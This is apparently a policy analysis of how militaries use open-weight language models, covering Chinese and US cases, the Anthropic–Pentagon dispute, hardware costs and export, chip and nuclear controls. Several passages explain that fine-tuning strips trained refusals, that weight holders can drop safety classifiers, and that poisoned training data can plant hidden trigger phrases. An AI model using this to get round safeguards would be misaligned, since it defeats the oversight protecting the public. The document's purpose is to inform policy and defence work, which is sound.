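| Office and technical work | Research by aircraft designers | A user's public statement |

The evidence is strongest for reading, summarising and research, and weakest for planning battles, perhaps partly because planning systems are more secret. Office work may also be more common than the table suggests, because a clerk can draft a memo with a model already on the network without anyone issuing a tender. Chinese police forces, which are separate from the PLA, offer a rough comparison. Cheung and Lau report that the police are testing DeepSeek for surveillance and for advising officers, but mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

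None of the Chinese cases described here involves a language model in nuclear weapon design, missile warning or launch decisions. The closest case is TRS. In a March 2025 press release, it advertised a simulation model built with DeepSeek's R1 and listed possible applications, including predicting how crises escalate and "strategic deterrence capabilities assessment". That phrase may cover nuclear weapons, which are part of China's strategic deterrent, but it could also refer to conventional missiles, space or cyber forces. Haver reports no buyer for the deterrence application.

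The university that trains engineers for the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, also filed a patent for a system that, according to Reuters, detects targets in remote-sensing data such as satellite images. The system could help find an enemy's launchers or ships, but that is a task for image recognition rather than a language model. A military would be very unlikely to advertise nuclear work on a public procurement site, so the lack of documents is only weak evidence that none uses openly available language models for it.

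### The United States and its allies

Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use until November 2024, when it made an exception for US security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. The change came days after the first reports about ChatBIT. Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to several other allies and to NATO and European Union institutions.

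The uses announced at the time resemble those in the Chinese patents. Oracle was building a tool to help technicians search aircraft maintenance documents, Lockheed Martin used Llama to write code and analyse data, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations. These were companies' statements about their own products, and permission for an alliance to use a model doesn't show that any particular army has used it.

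OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. By November, military contractors had begun trying them, according to Wired. One was Lilt, a translation company whose software helps the US military to analyse foreign intelligence. Because the material is sensitive, the software has to run on government computers without an internet connection, so it cannot use a model that is available only through its provider's servers. Some contractors told Wired that OpenAI's models lagged behind rivals in abilities they needed. For example, the models handle only text, while intelligence often arrives as images or sound.

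EdgeRunner AI has published the most detailed test of such a model. In *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), the company describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites to produce a model that can run on a computer without a network connection. It compared this model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on four new sets of questions about ground combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge.

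The company reports that the small model matched or beat GPT-5 on all four sets, with two exceptions. GPT-5 did better on battlefield medicine when the models had the most time to reason, and on general knowledge when they had the least. After fine-tuning, the small model still scored about as well as the original on six standard tests of general ability, apart from one result in mathematics.

EdgeRunner made the model, wrote the test questions and ran the comparison, so it could have chosen questions that suited its product, even unintentionally. The result is plausible for questions about military procedure, because the small model was trained on manuals that contain the answers and GPT-5 may not have been. It is weaker evidence about judgement, which a soldier needs when the manual doesn't fit the situation. A stronger test would use new questions written by independent examiners, give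 GPT-5 the same manuals to consult, and measure how quickly and correctly soldiers complete a task with each model.

### Other states and armed groups

Documented examples of military use outside China and the United States are hard to find, but this is not good evidence that such use is rare. More researchers read China's patents and tenders than those of most other countries. A government can also download a model without signing a contract with its developer or announcing that it has done so.

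Armed groups leave even less of a record, since they publish no tenders and file no patents. If a group runs a downloaded model on a laptop, investigators will probably learn of it only by seizing the computer or tracing an attack.

Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into the systems of several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model. An armed group could use the same tool against a ministry or a power company. The breaches alone don't show how much more the attacker could do with the model than with older hacking tools.

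## What does open release add, and who gains from it?

Neither a Chinese military unit with sensitive source code nor an American contractor with intercepted documents can send that material to a chatbot company's servers. With an open-weight model, they can process it on their own computers without anyone's permission. A closed model can also work if the provider cooperates, so the value of open release depends on whether a provider would sell to the user, and on what terms.

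### What changes when the user holds the weights

A technician can copy an open-weight model's parameters, also called weights, onto a disk, carry it into a secure building and run the model there. The same copy works on a submarine or in a headquarters whose communications the enemy is jamming.

The user can also train the model on classified reports. A model trained on public text may not recognise a force's own abbreviations, equipment codes or report formats. Fine-tuning on several years of the force's reports could correct this without any outside company seeing them. But a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so a unit that trains one on both secret and top secret reports has to treat the finished model as top secret.

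Holding the weights also makes it easier to change suppliers. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that military models may need retuning with government data as conditions change. Any qualified company can retune an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor. CSIS adds that the performance of closed models has drifted over time. An army with its own copy can keep using the version it tested, but that version will lack information about newer weapons unless someone supplies it.

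Users who run an open model themselves have no provider that can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close their account. Because they hold the model's weights, they can also remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. But they lose the provider's help, so they need people who can install, test and repair the model.

### What Anthropic could and could not control

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that a closed provider may have little control over its model once a military has it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the main facts of this arrangement, which neither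 side disputed.

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running software that monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or directly see what the military did with the model.

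The policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would oppose Claude's use in nuclear operations, and that Amodei said it would not.

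The conflict began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which treated Claude as a danger. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which treated Claude as essential to national security.

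After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk under two laws. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) summarises a CNBC report that the military still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it.

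#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, a Washington appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

The parties disagreed partly over what a developer can do to a model after delivery. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic had a back door into deployed copies of Claude. Its lawyers later dropped that claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's critical analysis of the appeals court's ruling, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

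Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national security tasks (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

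The technical findings are compatible, since Anthropic could not interfere with a copy that was already running but could decide how to train the next one. A user who downloads an open-weight model has the same protection against interference with that copy, and the same uncertainty about what future versions will contain or whether the developer will release any.

#### Where the dispute ended

Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports that a government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions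 in the court record.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant it.

Anthropic's practical power was to refuse a contract. The company says the resulting blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Pentagon had to replace a model it was using in a war, and gave itself almost seven months to do so from the formal security-risk designation in early March.

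In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Anthropic's on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It did not need open-weight models to escape Anthropic's terms, because a rich buyer with several competing sellers can reject one company's conditions and go to another. Open release makes a much bigger difference to a buyer that every seller turns away.

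### How long a lead lasts

The lag between open-weight and closed models shows how long such a buyer has to wait. Researchers estimate the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first reached that score. If an open-weight model scores 60 in May and a closed model first scored 60 in January, the lag is four months.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the lag was about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. In a September test, an American developer found Zhipu's model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits. Michael had already called Mythos a "national security moment" in May, according to Freedom Bunker, which suggests a rough lag of four months or more. This is one company's test of one skill, so it doesn't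 show whether the gap is closing.

These lags are short by military standards. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top secret clearance. In that time, open-weight models would catch up with a closed model that had a four-month lead, and then with three successors released one after another. If an army relies only on access to the best current model, its rivals may download an equal one before its own units have learned to use theirs.

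The army can stay a few months ahead by continuing to upgrade. The value of this lead depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task they can complete doubles every *D* months and the army is *L* months ahead, its model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With the seven-month doubling that Allison and Herzog used in their fastest scenario, a four-month lead gives a ratio of about 1.5 and a seven-month lead a ratio of 2. If task length doubles every four months, the same leads give ratios of 2 and 3.4.

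How much a lead matters also depends on the task. Staff who summarise reports lose little by using a slightly older model. In cyber operations, a four-month lead might decide the outcome, because a defender with the better model could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model that could find them.

The published lags may understate how far behind open-weight models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at other work. The lags also describe the best open-weight models, which are often too large to run on a single laptop, so a user with only a laptop has to use a weaker model.

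### The hardware a user needs

The memory that a model's parameters take up is simple to calculate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in 2 bytes. Users can compress each one to 1 byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
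| 13 billion | 2 | 26 GB | One graphics card with 32 GB |
| 13 billion | 0.5 | 6.5 GB | A good laptop |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB (1 TB) | Two servers, each with eight 80 GB chips |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | One such server |

Almost anyone, including an armed group, can run the 13-billion-parameter model, which is the same size as the one behind ChatBIT. The trillion-parameter model needs servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, but a ministry, a university or a large company can afford them. Two of these servers cost less than a modern tank and draw about 20 kilowatts plus cooling, which a generator on a trailer can supply.

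The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. A typical 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers and stores two lists of 5,120 numbers per layer for every token. At 2 bytes a number, that is 2 × 40 × 5,120 × 2 bytes, or about 0.8 MB per token. A document of 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) adds 1.6 GB, which still fits on the 32 GB card. A staff that loads a hundred such documents at once needs a bigger machine or a model that uses less memory.

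Memory also limits speed. To produce each token, the computer must read every parameter the model uses for that token. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB a second can read 26 GB of parameters about 38 times a second, so it produces at most 38 tokens a second for one user. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could produce about 15 tokens a second with the compressed model. It would write a 500-token summary in just over half a minute, which is fast enough for clerical work but far too slow to steer a drone. Many very large models run faster because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the computer must still hold all the parameters in memory.

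Training needs much more memory. The usual method of retraining every parameter takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 208 GB for the smaller model and 16 TB for the larger one. Retraining the larger model would need at least 200 of the 80 GB chips. Low-rank adaptation, which Chinese researchers used on Llama, avoids most of this memory use.

CSIS reports that industry leaders have spent tens of billions of dollars to develop and deploy leading models. Users of an openly released model avoid that expense and pay only for hardware and staff, which almost any government could afford.

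### Four users compared

A model is only one part of a military system. The table compares four kinds of user by whether they could get a good model without open release and by what other parts of the system they have.

| User | A good model without open release? | What open weights add | Sensors, data, staff and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | Yes, by training or buying one | More suppliers, and copies for isolated units | Plenty of all four, and usually nuclear material |
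| Middle power | Usually, by buying one | Less dependence on a foreign provider, and a base for its own model | Trained staff and modern weapons, but fewer satellites and less data |
| Poor state | Often, unless sanctions prevent it | Secrecy, and access despite sanctions | Few sensors, thin records and few specialists |
| Armed group | Only by hiding who it is | Access, with no records at a provider | Light weapons, cheap drones and few trained people |

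A major power probably gains most from language models in general, because it has the most to read. The officer with 500 reports in the earlier example needs more than 13 hours to read them. An armed group with 20 reports of the same length can read them in about half an hour, so even a perfect summary could save it no more than that. The summary also would not give the group any new satellite images.

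Open release may help middle powers most, because they have the officers, aircraft and communications to use a good model but can't afford to develop a leading one. Some civil programmes already build on other countries' open models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March with Japanese government funding as the country's largest model, builds on DeepSeek V3. Another government-funded Japanese model and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion build on Alibaba's Qwen.

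None of these is a military system, but a middle power could adapt an open-weight model for its armed forces in the same way. Japan or Singapore might not want a Chinese model in a command post, however. China can't withdraw weights that another country has already copied, though it could restrict later releases. If it did, that country would still have a working model, which would slowly fall behind newer ones. Unlike a customer whose provider cuts off access overnight, the country would have time to find another supplier.

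A poor state may value open weights more for political reasons than for financial ones. Closed providers sell to customers in many countries for a few dollars per task, so open weights mainly benefit a government that is under sanctions or doesn't want a foreign company to see its questions. The winner of the Metaculus Cup was built cheaply, which suggests that a poor state could get useful forecasts for little money. But Nemkova's results for countries with little news coverage suggest that a model's forecasts may be least accurate for the state's own region.

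An armed group gains most from open release in tasks that need little besides a computer. It could use a downloaded model to translate messages, write propaganda, search public information about an official or look for weaknesses in a network, as the attacker on South Korean banks apparently did. A group can often do these things with a closed model under a false name too, but the provider might notice and close the account. A model can also write a plan for a large offensive, but the group lacks the forces to carry it out, such as an armoured division.

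The limits of what open release adds are clearest in nuclear work, because a model cannot supply fissile material. Open release benefits a state that already has the material and wants to hide its interest in a weapon. If the state's engineers put thousands of technical questions to a closed provider's model, it might refuse to answer, and the provider would have a record it could pass to investigators. If they use a downloaded model, the record stays on their own computers.

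### Has policy watched the wrong weapons?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have concentrated on whether models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It argues that they have neglected how militaries already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

According to Khlaaf and colleagues, developers train commercial models on vast amounts of text that includes personal information, some copied from websites and some bought from data brokers. The same kind of information is valuable for deciding whom to watch or attack. The researchers therefore see commercial models as a link between personal data that companies collected for advertising and the target lists of automated weapons. Because the models are widely available, any adversary could use them to choose targets.

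They conclude that the usual remedies don't address the danger. Rules based on computing power, such as the 2023 US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, covered almost no models at the time. They also argue that keeping weights secret doesn't help enough, because attackers can extract training data and even parameters by studying a closed model's answers. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets, and perhaps separating military systems from commercial models altogether.

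The criticism of priorities remains persuasive for nuclear weapons, since information is not the main obstacle to building one and militaries have shown the clearest interest in using language models for intelligence work. The strike on the school in Minab also shows that faulty target data can lead to many deaths even with conventional weapons. However, attention to one danger need not reduce attention to the other, and a rare nuclear attack could do more harm than many surveillance systems.

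The claim about personal data is weaker. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that their main examples, the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, are not general-purpose models. These systems show that personal data can feed an error-prone targeting system, but the data need not come from a language model's training. To find a person, an army needs recent phone records, camera images or informants, because a model's training data can't show where he has been since training ended.

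Another of their examples supports the same conclusion. People used a face recognition service to find web pages about a stranger, then had a language model pick out the stranger's name and job. Removing personal data from the model's training would not have prevented this, because the details came from the web pages at the time of the search and the model only needed to be good at reading. For surveillance, then, open release mainly spreads the ability to sort, with little effort, data that the user already has or can find. A police state with many cameras gains more from this than an armed group with none.

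Khlaaf and colleagues also go too far in treating the release of weights as almost irrelevant. One attack they cite recovers only part of a closed model, and distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, whereas downloading an open model gives the user the whole model at once.

#### What major powers would do anyway

A ban on open weights would not take the technology away from the strongest militaries. The United States and China have the money, chips and engineers to train their own models, so they don't depend on open or even commercial ones. Khlaaf and colleagues expect that states may build models exclusively for military use, and note that rules for commercial models would not cover these. Such models would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could observe their answers might still extract information from them.

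Ending open releases would not stop the leading powers, which can train their own models. It could still slow the spread of the technology to everyone else, who can't train a comparable model and would lose a good deal without the releases. A major power might even prefer a world without open-weight models, since its own advantage would then last longer.

CSIS argues that without open-weight models, the United States would also lose some competition among its military software suppliers. Training is so expensive that a few companies may come to dominate the market, as happened in American shipbuilding and aerospace. Open-weight models let smaller firms compete to adapt and maintain military software, which should strengthen the Pentagon's negotiating position. CSIS compares this to aircraft repair. In a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army turned down a bid $3.6 billion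 lower than the winning one, partly to get the technical data that other companies would need for maintenance.

The Anthropic dispute later gave this argument some support, because a customer who holds the weights can't lose a model when negotiations fail. But the Pentagon's turn to other closed models suggests that competition among a few large developers may be enough to protect a buyer of its size. The benefit of open weights is plausible, but its financial value hasn't been established. CSIS calls its own evidence preliminary and asks the Pentagon to record where it uses open-weight models and what they cost or save.

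CSIS and Khlaaf and colleagues disagree most directly about security. CSIS expects more outsiders to find faults in a model if they can examine its weights, as programmers do with open-source software. Khlaaf and colleagues answer that a military must be able to trace where a system's data and human feedback came from, which is rarely possible with commercial models. Someone could have planted examples in the training data that make the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input.

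Having a model's weights helps testers look for a hidden trigger phrase but doesn't solve the problem, because developers can publish the weights without the training data. Testers can't try every possible phrase, since there are about 3 × 10^23 combinations of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Researchers with the weights can study the model's internal calculations for signs of a trigger, which an ordinary customer of a closed model can't do, but finding none would be weak reassurance for an army about to connect the model to its targeting system.

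## Which controls still work once a model can be downloaded?

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it on its own servers, and every customer then uses the corrected version. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because the copies are on other people's computers. Controls on such models therefore have to apply before release, or restrict something other than the model, such as chips, uranium or the decisions that a military leaves to software.

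| Control | Whom it binds | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Developers who choose to filter | Missing knowledge takes longer to restore |
| Testing or withholding a model | The developer | None |
| Licence | Users whom the developer can find and sue | Deters some lawful users |
| Export rule on weights | Companies under the exporting country's law | None |
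| Limits on chips | Sellers and data centres that use American technology | Fewer copies can run at once |
| Limits on buying Chinese models | The buyers | Keeps the model out of their systems |
| Nuclear classifier | Users of a closed model | None |
| Control of nuclear material and equipment | States and suppliers that accept it | Blocks the physical work, however good the model's advice |
| Promises about use | Governments that make them | Limits the model's role, if governments keep their word |

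### Before release

Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, so further fine-tuning can make it accessible again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such safeguards consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters.

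Researchers tried to keep unwanted knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its pre-training data, using biology as a test case. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. The filter kept the roughly 92% of pre-training documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. A strict version removed all the others. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents rejected from the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

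O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and found that filtering the training data caused no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards had.

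A government could mount a much larger attack than the one tested, which used only about one 1,800th as much text as the original training. That attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, or roughly an hour on a server with eight modern chips. Suitable text might be harder to find than the computing power. But a filtered model can also use dangerous information from documents placed in its prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined such documents with fine-tuning.

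Later experiments suggest that filtering can be stronger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. In medicine, their largest model did roughly as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because militaries would want much larger models.

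In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that deliberately made a model worse at predicting medical text. To bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The model had only a billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for one a thousand times larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) rates strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

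These experiments removed knowledge of medicine, viruses and biological threats, so they provide only indirect evidence about nuclear knowledge. Filtering training data should work fairly well for nuclear knowledge too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. Text about weapon design is rare and uses distinctive terms, so a filter can remove much of it without making the model worse at unrelated tasks such as writing letters, although it may also remove some text on reactor engineering and medical physics.

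General planning skill is much harder to filter out than knowledge of weapon design, because a model can learn it from military history, logistics textbooks, chess commentary and business news. Removing all of these would make the model bad at planning civilian tasks, such as delivery routes, as well as battles. Forecasting also depends on ordinary text, about politics and economics. Filtering could therefore reduce a model's help with weapon design while leaving most of its value to a military staff.

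Filtering has limited benefit even for weapon design. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment worked from public literature, which a state's engineers could collect again and give to a filtered model. Those engineers would know what to look for, but a novice might not, so filtering probably hinders novices most.

Testing before release can lead a developer to withhold a model, but it doesn't prevent misuse by itself. A decision to release is harder to correct for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the provider of a closed model can add safeguards later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. The biology results suggest that testers running a demanding nuclear test should remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on technical text and give it relevant documents, all in the same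 trial.

A developer can also withhold a model or give it to a few trusted users before releasing it more widely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because it was too powerful and unpredictable. By September, an American developer had found Zhipu's open-weight model comparable to Mythos at building cyber exploits. Withholding a model therefore delays the spread of its capabilities, perhaps by only a few months. That delay is more useful in cyber defence than against a nuclear programme that will take years anyway.

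### At release

Meta's licence forbade military use of Llama until November 2024, but researchers at the PLA's academy still used the model to build ChatBIT. A licence works only if the developer can discover a violation and take the violator to court. Meta's ban probably restrained American defence contractors more than Chinese ones, since Meta could easily have sued a company such as Lockheed Martin.

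A government can enforce an export rule, but the United States has never applied one to open-weight models. In July 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict them "at this time" (NTIA, 2024). The agency found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and to be able to respond quickly to specific risks.

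The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Each improvement in open-weight models would have freed more closed models from control. Exempting weaker closed models was logical, because blocking their export achieves little if anyone can download a stronger model.

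In May 2025, the Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce it. But a year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, ruled in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until the Commerce Department formally withdrew it.

The department did so on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirm that the new rule also removed the control on model weights. Nobody ever enforced that control, so its history doesn't show whether such a rule could keep closed weights from an adversary.

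### Chips, Chinese models and classifiers

The November rule instead tightens the limits on advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. To address this gap, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other listed countries. Its stated reasons include the use of advanced AI to develop more effective weapons of mass destruction.

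A "large amount" means more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, and about a year for a run a tenth of that size. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models.

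Chip limits are a much smaller obstacle to using models than to developing them. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model described earlier takes up 16 chips, so 750 chips could hold 46 copies. A military unit that needs one copy for its intelligence reports could also use Huawei chips. Chip limits may slow the development of the next Chinese models, including the open-weight ones that other countries would download, but a unit that already has a model can keep it.

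Enforcement is also imperfect. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that the Singapore company Megaspeed diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The US government has also licensed some sales to China, including sales of the H200. The November rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

Restrictions on American use of Chinese models have a different purpose. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, July 2026) relayed an Axios report that officials were considering procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. In November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese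 models but had not restricted the developers, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

A ban on Chinese models in federal work could protect an agency from a hidden trigger phrase or from depending on a rival's technology. It would not slow the PLA, which would still have the models and the engineers who adapt them. Blacklisting the developers might reduce their income and therefore limit their later work, but this effect would be indirect and slow.

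Classifiers for nuclear requests work only for closed models. A provider can use them to block questions about weapon building and spot suspicious accounts, but users of a downloaded model run it with their own software and can leave the classifier out. A closed provider that sells to a government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, may also lose this control.

### Controls on material and equipment

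The strongest controls on building a nuclear weapon long predate language models and apply to materials and equipment. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in a plant's accounts, whereas a file can be copied without its owner noticing. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they find there, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Nearly fifty governments coordinate their export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, requiring companies to get a licence to sell specialised nuclear equipment abroad.

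These controls restrict the steps that a model helps with least. In the earlier example of a ten-year weapons programme, a model could save at most the two years of information-bound work, so keeping nuclear knowledge out of every model could prevent only that saving. Denying the state fissile material would prevent it from building a weapon, whether or not it used a model.

Inspection and export controls also have gaps. States with nuclear weapons keep most of their military material outside inspection, and a government can expel inspectors, as North Korea has done. A buyer can deceive an exporter through a front company, and a language model could make the paperwork more convincing. The most difficult case is a state that already has enough material, like the one in the three-year example, and stops cooperating. Inspectors would have to notice the change quickly, and other governments would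 have to act on their warning.

### Promises about human control

Militaries can also agree to limit what they let a model do. China and the United States held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries still reached an agreement on nuclear weapons in Peru that November.

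The newspaper describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes narrower wording about "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording leaves both countries free to use language models in warning, targeting and crisis advice.

The United Nations General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI. Its resolutions can put political pressure on governments, but they are recommendations and do not bind the states with nuclear weapons.

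After their summit in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to continue talking about AI. In its account, the United States also announced a channel for reporting incidents. According to War on the Rocks, neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of enforcement or verification, and both are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Verification would be difficult even if both sides wanted it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a server used for civilian work can also be used for military work, such as summarising enemy messages.

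Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, one of those experts, said the leaders should hear quickly of any incident that affected nuclear command systems. A prompt warning might keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the country responsible discovered the accident in time and was willing to admit it.

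The diplomacy has since touched on military decisions, but only in general terms. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include ways to test advanced models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He later told CNBC that Trump and Xi, meeting in China that month, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

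A government might say people are "involved" even in White's Predict-Act scheme, because they set the threshold in advance. A useful agreement would specify which decisions a person must make and what information that person must see first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that without such limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

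### Should governments restrict open models?

Supporters of restrictions can point out that release is irreversible and that no known safeguard withstands a determined attacker. If open-weight models stay a few months behind closed ones, each dangerous ability will soon reach people no provider would accept as customers. A government that waits for proof of serious harm may get that proof only after thousands of people have copied the model.

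Opponents of restrictions answer that they would harm useful work. NTIA argued that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers and nonprofits. Safety research would also suffer, because outside researchers need access to a model's weights to test how easily someone can undo its safeguards.

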